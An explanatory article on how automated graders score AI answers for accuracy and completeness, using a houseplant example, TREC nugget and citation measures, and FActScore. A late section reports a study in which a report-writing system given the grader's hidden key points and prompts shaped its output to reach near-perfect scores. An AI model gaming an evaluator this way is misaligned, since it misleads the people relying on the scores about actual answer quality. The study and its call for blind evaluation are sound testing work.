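# How Automated Graders Score AI Answers for Accuracy, Completeness and Unsupported Statements

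## What a grader compares: statements, key points and the reference text

An automated grader is a program that scores an AI system's answer by comparing it with a reference text. Most graders today are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, following written instructions. The reference text can be a source document, a set of passages from a search engine, an answer written by an expert or a list of facts. Researchers use graders to compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions, mainly because human checking is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. At that rate, checking the 6,500 biographies in their larger comparison by hand would have cost about $26,000.

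An answer of several sentences is rarely right or wrong as a whole. In the same study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information it did not. A single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would lose most of that detail and would not show whether an answer got something wrong or left something out.

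### From an answer to a score

Scoring systems disagree about how much accuracy and completeness should count, but most of them go through similar steps. Suppose that someone asks how to repot a houseplant, and that the reference text is this invented gardening leaflet:

Repot houseplants in spring, using fresh potting compost and a pot one size larger with drainage holes. It helps to water the plant the day before and to loosen any roots that circle the root ball. Water the plant well once it is in its new pot, then wait six weeks before you feed it.

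The grader first splits the answer into statements. FActScore uses "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, so "repot in spring, using fresh compost" becomes two statements. Each statement has to make sense by itself, so "it" might be replaced with "the new pot". Language models seem to split answers well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 statements that a model had split out of 15 answers. Of these, 409 were true to the original answer and 397 made sense without context, and the model missed only three statements.

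The choice of how finely to split the texts affects the score. If the grader treats the size of the pot and its drainage holes as one item in the leaflet but as two in the answer, it has no good way to mark an answer that gets the size right but leaves out the holes. *LongRecall* (2025) therefore describes a method that splits both texts at the same level of detail, entry by entry where the reference is a list and clause by clause where people have annotated it that way.

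Next the grader labels each statement:

- **Supported**: the statement follows from the reference text.
- **Contradicted**: the statement conflicts with the reference text. "Repot in autumn" conflicts with the leaflet.
- **Unsupported**: the reference text neither confirms the statement nor conflicts with it. "Cacti need gritty compost" is unsupported, since the leaflet contains nothing about cacti.

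Not every system keeps these labels apart. FActScore has a single label, "Not-supported", for every relevant statement that fails the check. Min and colleagues examined 30 such statements from the search engine Perplexity and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven could be rejected only by reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something that it probably would have if it were true, such as an actress's part in a well-known film. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) but counts only "supported" in the answer's favour.

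From the labels comes the first of two basic measures:

Precision = number of supported statements ÷ number of all statements

For some of its tests, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) leaves unsupported statements, those that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, out of the denominator of this fraction. An answer with six supported statements, three unsupported and one contradicted then has a precision of 6/7 = 0.86 instead of 6/10 = 0.60. The difference can be large in practice. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tested six language models on three kinds of long answer and found that unsupported statements were the largest group for every model and every kind of answer. The models were fairly old by 2026 standards, and the finding partly reflects how much evidence the search found.

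Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so the grader also needs a list of key points, the pieces of information that a good answer should contain. The leaflet has eight. Five are essential: the season, the size of the pot, the drainage holes, the fresh compost and the watering afterwards. The other three are useful: watering the day before, loosening the roots and waiting six weeks to feed. The grader marks each point that the answer covers.

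Coverage = number of key points covered ÷ number of all key points

Precision is the fraction of statements in the answer that are supported, while coverage is the fraction of points on the list that the answer includes. A supported statement about a side issue therefore raises precision but not coverage.

Drawing up the list is harder than it looks when nobody has written a leaflet. Jafari and colleagues build one automatically. Their program retrieves documents for the question, has a language model extract short facts from each passage, and merges near-duplicates. A model then rates every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, into one importance value. With equal weights of one half, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for centrality gets (1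 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. That allows a second version of coverage:

Weighted coverage = total importance of the key points covered ÷ total importance of all key points

Models generally scored higher on this measure because they were more likely to include the important facts than the full set. The results still depend on which documents the search found. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoided that problem by using Formula 1 races, which have a complete record, as few subjects do. A program can use the public timing data to work out every checkable fact about, for example, a decision to change tyres: the lap, the type of tyre, the number of stops and the finishing position.

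Many systems then combine precision (P) and coverage (C) into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × C ÷ (β² × P + C)

β (beta) sets how much weight precision and coverage each get. At β = 1 the formula gives their harmonic mean, known as F1, which stays close to the lower value, so an answer that is strong on one measure and weak on the other scores low. A β of 2 gives more weight to coverage, and a β of 0.5 gives more weight to precision.

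Santillana's results show why it helps to combine precision with coverage. An answer consisting of one safe statement scores a perfect 1.0 on precision alone. Among six leading models explaining race decisions in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.887, just 0.001 above GPT-5.5. But it covered only 0.462 of the key points, and its F1 of 0.61 was the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.83, with a precision of 0.815 and a coverage of 0.844. Favouring precision with β = 0.5 narrows the gap, giving Grok 0.75 and Claude 0.82, but Grok overtakes Claude only when β falls below about 0.32. In English, Grok covered far more key points and had the highest F1, so the Portuguese result doesn't show that it is terse in general.

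### Support is not truth

A statement is "supported" if a particular text backs it up. Min and colleagues chose this definition because sources conflict and, in their view, users should decide which one to trust. It also means that an answer repeating a mistake in the leaflet would count as supported.

The opposite case, a statement that is true but absent from the text, is more common. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a London mayoral election. One system's summary put the election in 2016. The year was right, but the summary was unfaithful on that point because the article did not contain it. Researchers call both made-up and unsupported material "hallucination", which blurs the distinction. By the strict definition, which counts anything the article does not support, 77% of the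 one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles contained hallucinations, presumably because the journalists knew more than they had put in the article. When the summarising systems of 2020 added information from outside the article, more than 90% of it was wrong.

As models improve, true details that are missing from the reference make up a larger share of what a strict grader marks down. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of hallucination. Under the faithfulness definition, an answer is a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the factual definition, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference doesn't support is therefore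 a hallucination under the faithfulness definition but not under the factual one.

To see how often this happens, the team collected 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A person labelled every answer using the factual definition, looking things up where necessary, and seven language models then graded the same answers. Under a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had judged correct. Under an instruction that distinguished "absent from the reference" from "contradicted by the reference", it flagged only 40 of them, but it missed 17 real hallucinations, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only slightly, from 28 to 24.

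Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is still often the right target for summaries and for answers built on retrieved documents, where the user wants to know what those documents contain. Their references were also very short, sometimes a single name, so true additions were almost unavoidable. But a grader's instructions have to specify whether it should check statements for faithfulness to the reference or for truth, however capable the grader is.

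### Errors and omissions

An answer can be entirely accurate and still omit the one condition that the reader needed, and a grader that checks only the answer's statements won't find the omission. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) calls omission a "silent" failure and reports that it was more common than hallucination in the mental health answers it examined. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assess answers about scientific papers using separate codes for "incomplete" and "incorrect", and an answer can receive both.

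Readers care about completeness too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) fitted a simple statistical model to people's choices between pairs of long answers. Coherence and completeness predicted the choices best, ahead of factuality. These choices show what people prefer, and people comparing two answers may not notice an error.

Graders verify what is present more easily than what is absent, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) states, so some researchers have tried a different way to detect omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) alters one fact in the source, such as changing "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and leaves the summary unchanged. It then measures how much the probability that a language model assigns to the summary falls. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact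 and hardly move if it doesn't. Given one summary with the fact and one without, the method identified the omission about 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler version of the method achieved only 59% to 62% after a correction for changes of wording. Both versions still require someone to specify the fact that the summary should contain.

Older automatic scores compare words, so they cannot distinguish an unsupported statement from a contradicted one or show that a key point is missing. ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Its variant ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples from question answering, where researchers often accept an answer if its ROUGE-L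 score reaches 0.3. The answer "23 episodes" shares one of its two words with the correct "24 episodes", so it scores 0.5 and passes. "Elevation" scores zero against "relief", although either is a fair answer to what a topographic map shows. A correct twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* scores only about 0.15 against the reference "1813" because it is longer. The problem gets worse in long texts. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that high overlap elsewhere in the text can hide a small factual change. Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for a program trained to tell whether one text follows from another.

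### Two answers about a houseplant

Here are two invented answers to the question about repotting.

**Answer A:** "Repot your plant in spring. Choose a pot one size up from the old one, with drainage holes, and fill it with fresh potting compost."

**Answer B:** "Spring is the time to repot. Roots growing out of the bottom of the pot are a sign that the plant has outgrown it. Water the plant the day before. Pick a pot one size larger, with holes for drainage. Unglazed clay pots keep compost moist for longer than plastic ones. Loosen any circling roots, use fresh potting compost, and water the plant once it is in. Start feeding it the same week."

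Checked against the leaflet, the statements get these labels:

| Statement | Label | Key point covered |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Repot in spring | Supported | Season (essential) |
| A2. Choose a pot one size larger | Supported | Pot size (essential) |
| A3. The pot should have drainage holes | Supported | Drainage holes (essential) |
| A4. Use fresh potting compost | Supported | Fresh compost (essential) |
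| B1. Repot in spring | Supported | Season (essential) |
| B2. Roots growing out of the pot are a sign that the plant has outgrown it | Unsupported | None |
| B3. Water the plant the day before | Supported | Watering beforehand (useful) |
| B4. Choose a pot one size larger | Supported | Pot size (essential) |
| B5. The pot should have drainage holes | Supported | Drainage holes (essential) |
| B6. Unglazed clay pots keep compost moist for longer than plastic ones | Unsupported | None |
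| B7. Loosen circling roots | Supported | Loosening roots (useful) |
| B8. Use fresh potting compost | Supported | Fresh compost (essential) |
| B9. Water the plant after repotting | Supported | Watering afterwards (essential) |
| B10. Start feeding the same week | Contradicted | None; conflicts with the six-week wait (useful) |

B2 and B6 have the same label, and a grader that has only the leaflet cannot tell them apart. But gardeners would accept B2 and reject B6, because unglazed clay lets water evaporate through its sides.

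All four statements in Answer A are supported, so its precision is 4/4 = 1.0. It covers four of the eight key points, so its coverage is 4/8 = 0.5, and the one essential point it misses is watering the plant afterwards. Answer B has seven supported statements out of ten, a precision of 7/10 = 0.7. It covers seven of the eight key points, including all five essential ones, so its coverage is 7/8 = 0.875. Someone following Answer A would make no mistakes but might leave the plant dry, while someone following Answer B would water it properly but feed it too soon. Published scoring systems differ in how they weigh these faults, so they may rank the two answers differently.

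## TREC: coverage of key points and support from citations as two separate scores

Answer A to the houseplant question has better precision, but Answer B has better coverage. One way to handle such a conflict is to report the two scores separately, as organisers do at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a large yearly evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC, which had its 34th year in 2025, consists of tracks, each with its own task. The organisers of a track publish questions and a collection of documents, research teams submit their systems' answers, and NIST's trained assessors judge as many as time allows. TREC calls one system's answers to the whole set of questions a "run". People and language models often grade the same runs, so researchers can also use TREC to test how far automatic scores can replace human ones.

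### Definition questions in 2003

TREC's use of key points goes back to definition questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mold?". A definition can be partly right, so assessors couldn't simply mark it right or wrong as they could a short factual answer. Ellen Voorhees of NIST described a trial of a new method, with 25 questions and eight runs, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003). That year's question answering track then used the method. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the track scored three types of question separately, including definitions.

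In the trial, an assessor read all the responses to a question and listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contains or doesn't. The assessor marked some as vital, meaning that a good definition must include them. Later TREC papers call the rest "okay". The assessor then ticked off the facts each response contained, counting repeated facts once.

Coverage is easy to work out from these ticks. Precision is harder, because it requires a count of every fact in the response, including those that aren't on the list. Assessors had tried this before the trial and found it unworkable. It isn't obvious, for instance, how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". But coverage alone wouldn't do either, since a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Voorhees therefore used length as a crude substitute for precision:

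Allowance = 100 characters × number of key points covered, vital or okay

Precision = 1 if the response is within its allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

Coverage = number of vital points covered ÷ number of all vital points

The length excludes spaces. Okay points don't count towards coverage, but each one in a response adds 100 characters to the length allowance, so a system neither gains nor loses much by mentioning them.

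The final score was an F-score with β = 5, which weights coverage much more heavily than precision. Voorhees's example is a response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" that covers two of three vital points (actor and accident, but not treatment) and one okay point (his activism). Its coverage is 2/3. Its precision is 1 because it is about 170 characters long, within its allowance of 300. The score is therefore 26 × 1 × 0.667 ÷ (25 × 1 + 0.667) = 0.68.

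With β = 5, length matters very little. A response that covers every vital point but runs to twice its allowance has a precision of 0.5 and still scores 0.96. Voorhees called the value arbitrary, but chose it partly because length is a rough measure and partly because the assessors had put content first. When precision counted for more, a system that wrote 165 characters on average overtook the trial's winner, which averaged 936. The choice of assessor affected the ranking less. When two assessors each made their own lists, only two closely matched systems changed places.

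Both houseplant answers are well within their length allowances, with Answer A using 107 of 400 characters and Answer B using 316 of 700. If the leaflet's essential points count as vital, Answer A scores 0.81 and Answer B scores a perfect 1.0, despite its bad advice about feeding. A length allowance discourages padding but applies equally to true and false sentences.

### AutoNuggetizer

Writing lists of facts and checking answers against them by hand is slow. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) estimate that writing one list takes about two and a half hours. They built AutoNuggetizer, which uses a language model for both tasks, for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. The track had 301 questions from Bing search logs, a collection of 113 million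 passages and a limit of 400 words per answer. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, the Atlantic trade in enslaved people.

AutoNuggetizer works in five steps:

1. **Choose the documents.** A NIST assessor, or a program called UMBRELA, grades passages for relevance. Every passage that is at least "related" to the question goes forward.
2. **Extract key points.** GPT-4o reads the passages and keeps updating a single list of at most 30 points, each between one and twelve words long, with the most important first. The instructions tell it to avoid repetition.
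3. **Mark their importance.** The model labels each point "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The program then keeps the top 20, which mostly removes okay points.
4. **Match the points to the answer.** The model labels each point as fully supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer.
5. **Calculate the score.** Only full support earns credit.

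The word "support" runs in the opposite direction here from its use for statements. In step 4 the grader starts from a key point and looks for it in the answer, while a precision check starts from a statement in the answer and looks for it in the reference text. The main result is:

Strict vital score = number of vital points fully supported by the answer ÷ number of all vital points

A second version, the "all strict" score, counts vital and okay points equally. Pradeep and colleagues show five sample points for the triangle trade question, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer:

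| Key point | Importance | Found in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

On these five points alone, the strict vital score is 2/4 = 0.5 and the all strict score is 2/5 = 0.4. The partly covered point about firearms scores zero. If partial support counted as half a point, the vital score would rise to 2.5/4 = 0.63.

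The rest of the answer does not affect the score. A system could add an invented battle or a false date to every sentence and keep its score, as long as the vital points were still there. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that they measure only recall, their word for coverage. By this measure Answer B again beats Answer A, by 1.0 to 0.8, and its wrong advice about feeding does not lower its score. AutoNuggetizer also lacks the length allowance that mildly discouraged long answers in 2003, so only the word limit stops a system from writing more in the hope of hitting another point.

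For 2025 the organisers replaced short search queries with "narratives", which are requests of two or three sentences with several parts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about sport that covers athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment and training. Several models now propose key points, and GPT-4.1 merges them into one list. The organisers also added a coarser measure, sub-narrative coverage, which is the share of a request's parts for which the answer fully covers at least one key point. The best run that assessors graded entirely by hand covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital points, so even good systems tended to address most parts of a request without much depth.

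### Checking the citations

Invented statements do count in the RAG track, but in a separate check with its own scores. Systems have to cite a passage from the collection for what they write. An assessor or a model reads each sentence alongside the passage it cites and gives it a weight:

- **Full support (1):** the passage backs up everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support (0.5):** the passage backs up some of the sentence.
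- **No support (0):** the passage backs up none of it, or the sentence has no citation.

To save effort, assessors look only at the first citation in each sentence. Two scores come from the weights:

Weighted precision = sum of the weights ÷ number of citations checked

Weighted recall = sum of the weights ÷ number of sentences in the answer

Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate weighted precision and weighted recall with a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has a citation that partly supports it (weight 0.5), the second has one that fully supports it (weight 1), and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5.

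Precision and recall here both measure support for sentences already in the answer, so the name "recall" is confusing because the score doesn't measure coverage of key points. The two scores differ only when some sentences have no citation. One 2025 run, grilllab-gpt45-gen, had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, which means about 40% of its sentences had no citation.

A correct sentence with the wrong citation gets 0, and so does a sentence that its cited passage contradicts. If both houseplant answers cited the leaflet in every sentence, Answer A would score 2/2 = 1.0 and Answer B would score 4/7 = 0.57. The harmless remark about roots growing out of the pot would lower Answer B's score as much as the advice to start feeding too early.

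In the 2025 results, the two kinds of score were often only weakly related. The run with the best citation support, no-llm-refined, scored 0.84 on support but had a strict vital score of only 0.06, the lowest of the 20 runs whose coverage assessors graded by hand. The run with the best coverage, Kun-Third, had a strict vital score of 0.39 but a citation score of only 0.36. (The coverage results are for 22 narratives and the citation results for 17.) The track doesn't rank one score above the other, so anyone choosing between these two systems has to decide whether they prefer well-sourced answers that leave out nearly everything essential or fuller ones whose citations often fail to support them.

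### Auto-ARGUE: one score from both checks

A related family of TREC tracks combines coverage of key points with support from citations. James Mayfield and colleagues set out the framework, ARGUE, in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), and Auto-ARGUE is a version in which a language model makes the judgments. TREC's 2025 RAGTIME track used Auto-ARGUE to evaluate reports based on news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. NIST assessors wrote the key points as questions with known answers, with an average of 16 per request. Because people wrote the questions, *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes such an evaluation as only partly automatic.

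*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) defines three scores. Sentence support is the share of sentences whose citations all fully support them. Nugget coverage is the share of key points that the report gets right in a properly supported sentence. The third score is the F1 of the two. An invented claim therefore lowers sentence support and may also cancel the credit for a key point in the same sentence.

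RAGTIME gives no credit for partial support, because the assessors' label doesn't show which part of the sentence lacks backing. How a writer divides up sentences therefore matters a good deal. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out that a check on whole sentences has to judge several claims at once. If Answer B had said "water the plant once it is in, and start feeding it the same week", the good advice about watering would have received no credit because of the bad advice about feeding. In the RAG track, the same sentence would earn half a point for citation support and keep its coverage credit for watering.

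Using the leaflet's eight points and treating the leaflet as the source for every sentence, the houseplant answers come out almost level:

| | Sentence support | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2/2 = 1.0 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Answer B | 4/7 = 0.57 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.69 |

Answer B leads because the score also counts useful but inessential points. If only the five essential points counted, Answer A would score 0.89 and Answer B 0.73.

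A combined score can hide whether coverage or sentence support is weak. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, by Dietz and Yang, lists results from a 2026 competition that used Auto-ARGUE. Two runs that a reader would find very different finished next to each other, with F1 scores of 0.231 and 0.228. The first had a sentence support of 0.214 and a coverage of 0.378, while the second had a sentence support of 0.934 and a coverage of 0.149. Dietz and Yang's best entry came first with an F1 of 0.586 by copying sentences word for word from the documents it cited, which raised its sentence support to 0.965.

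Supporting statements with citations seems to be easier than covering the key points. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) found that, on an earlier report-writing task in which assessors applied ARGUE, the top runs scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure but below 0.5 on coverage of key points.

### Points that an answer should avoid

Neither AutoNuggetizer nor Auto-ARGUE distinguishes a harmful error from a merely unsupported remark. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes a list of "must have", "should have" and "avoid" points. An avoid point is information that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise unwanted, and an answer that contains it loses credit. For the houseplant question, an expert could add "feed the plant straight after repotting" as an avoid point. Answer B would then lose credit for that advice but not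 for the remark about roots.

An avoid point can catch an error only if somebody thinks of the error in advance. Dietz's tool makes this easier by showing the expert real answers from the systems under test, in random order and without the systems' names. The expert highlights passages or takes notes before a language model helps turn the notes into well-phrased points. The model isn't allowed to suggest its own points, because people who see a machine's proposal first tend to accept it. The expert can also preview which answers a point would match and change the weight of each category. This should catch mistakes that several systems make, but a new made-up claim in a later system would go unpenalized unless it happened to match a point on the list. The tool is still a prototype, and Dietz doesn't measure how avoid points affect scores or rankings.

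### How closely automatic scores match human ones

For the 2024 RAG track, Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer with NIST's assessors on 45 runs. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means the two rankings agree on the order of 90% of the pairs.

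When the assessors edited machine-made lists of key points and then did the matching by hand, their ranking of whole systems by strict vital score had a τ of 0.887 with the fully automatic ranking, which means the two agreed on about 94% of pairs of systems. When the assessors wrote the lists from scratch, τ fell to 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Some of the drop comes from using 20 questions instead of 36, since τ for the edited lists also fell, to 0.826, when the researchers used only 20 questions. The rest may be an anchoring effect, in which assessors who edit a machine's list end up close to it. They did more than approve the lists, though, as they spent about an hour on each.

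Agreement is much weaker for single questions. When the researchers ranked the systems separately on each question and averaged the results, τ was only between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the version of the score and on how the assessors made their lists. At the lower end, the automatic and human rankings ordered roughly one pair of systems in three differently. Averaging over dozens of questions partly cancels out the errors on individual ones, so the overall ranking can still be good. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is inadequate for finding what is wrong with individual answers.

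Most of the available improvement comes from letting people decide which points matter. When assessors edited the lists and GPT-4o did only the matching, the average τ for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662. This compromise takes fairly little human work, because people make a list only once per question, while the matching has to be repeated for every new system.

Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar pattern for strict vital scores in 2025. Agreement with fully manual grading was weakest when models did everything, including the choice of relevant documents. It was better when people chose the documents, and best when they also edited the key points. For sub-narrative coverage, automating the matching reduced the scatter for individual answers but made the ranking of whole systems somewhat less accurate.

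The scores themselves differed between models and human assessors. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the same edited lists, it marked 27% of the points as fully covered, while they marked 36%, and it used the "partial" label nearly three times as often. In 2025, GPT-4.1 did the matching and was more lenient. It gave all 20 runs that assessors graded by hand higher strict vital scores on the same key points. One run, Kun-Third, scored 0.39 with the assessors and 0.48 with the model. A strict vital score of 0.45 therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what did the matching.

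For citations, too, the model and the assessors agree more on rankings than on scores. In the 2025 RAG track, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked whole systems much as the assessors did. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute at that level, though it disagreed with the assessors more on single narratives. But it scored nearly every run higher than they did. It gave the run no-llm-refined 0.95 instead of 0.84, and it raised hltcoe-gpt5.searcher from 0.41 to 0.68, enough to move it ahead of many other runs.

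RAGTIME compared a model's individual judgments with people's. Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents they were meant to judge, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini for the rest. They first tested the model on 1,000 pairs that people had already labelled. About four in five of the pairs it marked as supported had the same label from a person (precision 0.815), and it found about four in five of the pairs that people had marked as supported (recall 0.814). Lawrie and colleagues would have liked higher scores, but when the track's coordinators rechecked a small sample of the assessors' work, they agreed with it about as often. Some of what looks like model error is therefore probably ordinary disagreement about what counts as support.

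### TREC 2026: coverage, length and what people prefer

By 2026 the RAG track allowed reports of up to 1,024 words, and GPT-6.1 Sol did the matching. People wrote two of the three lists of key points, and the third was generated automatically. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), whose team entered seven runs, describe the official results in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*. The table gives the strict vital scores for the whole track and for two of the team's runs. The run sol-research-first uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, and owa-glm5 uses the open-weight model GLM-5.

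| Key points | Questions | Best in track | Median | sol-research-first | owa-glm5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, written by people | 17 | 0.892 | 0.716 | 0.892 | 0.853 |
| Batch 2, written by people | 25 | 0.729 | 0.488 | 0.684 | 0.550 |
| Batch 2, automatic | 25 | 0.666 | 0.155 | 0.649 | 0.288 |

The last two rows cover the same answers to the same 25 questions, but the median falls from 0.488 to 0.155 with the automatic list. Scores fall sharply for middling systems but very little for the best ones. A longer and more detailed list could have this effect, but that is a guess. The scores separate the top systems less well than they seem to, because the team's four leading runs had no statistically significant differences on any coverage measure.

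Longer answers tended to score higher on coverage. Within each question, Zendel and colleagues ranked the answers by length and by coverage and calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The average was 0.42 in Batch 1 and 0.72, a strong link, with the automatic list in Batch 2. The better systems may simply write more, so this doesn't prove that padding raises the score. But when a score has no deduction for length or unsupported statements, developers have little reason to keep answers below the word limit.

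NIST's assessors also compared answers side by side and chose the better one. In Batch 1, where they judged the answers as a whole, they clearly preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first, even though owa-glm5 had covered fewer of the key points. It did better in these comparisons on 13 of the 17 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered a quarter of the vital points and sol-research-first covered three quarters, yet owa-glm5 won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first won six, tied two and lost six.

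Readability doesn't clearly explain why the assessors preferred owa-glm5. Its reports were easier to read, with sentences averaging 22 words instead of 35, and were shorter on 15 of the 17 questions. But the preference was no stronger on questions where the readability gap was wider, and differences in length didn't predict the assessors' choices. Tone, structure or the handling of uncertainty could all have played a part.

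In Batch 2 the assessors leaned the other way, towards sol-research-first, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). This batch used new questions and a new procedure, in which the assessors had to draw up key points from the documents before comparing any answers. Writing those key points could plausibly have made them care more about coverage, but because the questions changed too, the results don't show whether it did.

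The coverage score did reflect one obvious failure. owa-glm5 wrote a 922-word report on rules for using AI in hiring, and its review step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only the corrected sentence, and the software accepted those 21 words as the finished report. That report scored zero for coverage and lost all eight comparisons.

### Systems that know how the grader works

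All these results assume that systems have no information about what the grader will look for. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested what happens when systems do have it. They built a report-writing system called Crucible, gave some versions hidden information from Auto-ARGUE, and ran it on 19 requests from the 2024 NeuCLIR track. A version given the grader's key points wrote its report around them, and its coverage rose by about half. A version given the grader's prompts, the instructions that the grading model follows, ran its own draft through them and deleted every sentence that failed. This improved its citation support and raised the number of key points per sentence. Because the filter only removes sentences, coverage tended to fall, except in some short reports. With both the key points and the prompts, Crucible's scores were almost perfect.

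Some of the gain may be real, since a system that discards badly sourced sentences should be more trustworthy. But when the researchers compared two reports on the same request, one from the basic system and one from a version with both secrets, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. They also entered versions of Crucible in TREC 2025. Auto-ARGUE gave nearly the same excellent citation score to every version that had filtered its sentences with Auto-ARGUE's own prompts, while human assessors in the RAG track found clear differences between versions.

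A team can benefit in this way without cheating. Grading prompts are often public, and a language model asked to list the key points for a question will produce some of the same ones as an assessor. The overlap is likely to be larger when the official list starts as a model's draft, as in AutoNuggetizer. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which teams submit their systems to a platform that keeps the key points and prompts hidden.

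## FActScore and SAFE: the share of supported statements, corrected for short answers

TREC's coverage scores require a person or a model to list the key points for every question. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) need no such list, which makes them easy to apply to new questions. Both start from precision, the share of an answer's statements that are supported. They then use the number of statements as a rough substitute for coverage, so that a very short answer can't get the best score by making only a few safe statements. However, the number of statements doesn't show whether the answer includes the facts that the reader needed.

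### FActScore

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable facts. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity for a biography of each. The human version of the score has four steps:

1. **Set aside abstentions.** Replies that decline to answer drop out of the calculation.
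2. **Split the biography.** InstructGPT drafts a list of atomic facts and annotators correct it. They split the draft facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
3. **Check each fact.** Other annotators mark a fact as irrelevant if it has nothing to do with the person or depends on an earlier false claim. They look up the rest in Wikipedia and mark them as supported or not supported.
4. **Average.** Each biography's score is its precision, and the system's score is the mean over all the biographies it wrote.

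FActScore = average of (supported facts ÷ all facts) over the questions that the system answered

The published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones. If a biography says an actress appeared in a series she was never in, and adds that the series is a TV show, the biography loses credit for both facts.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
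|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These three systems are now outdated. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

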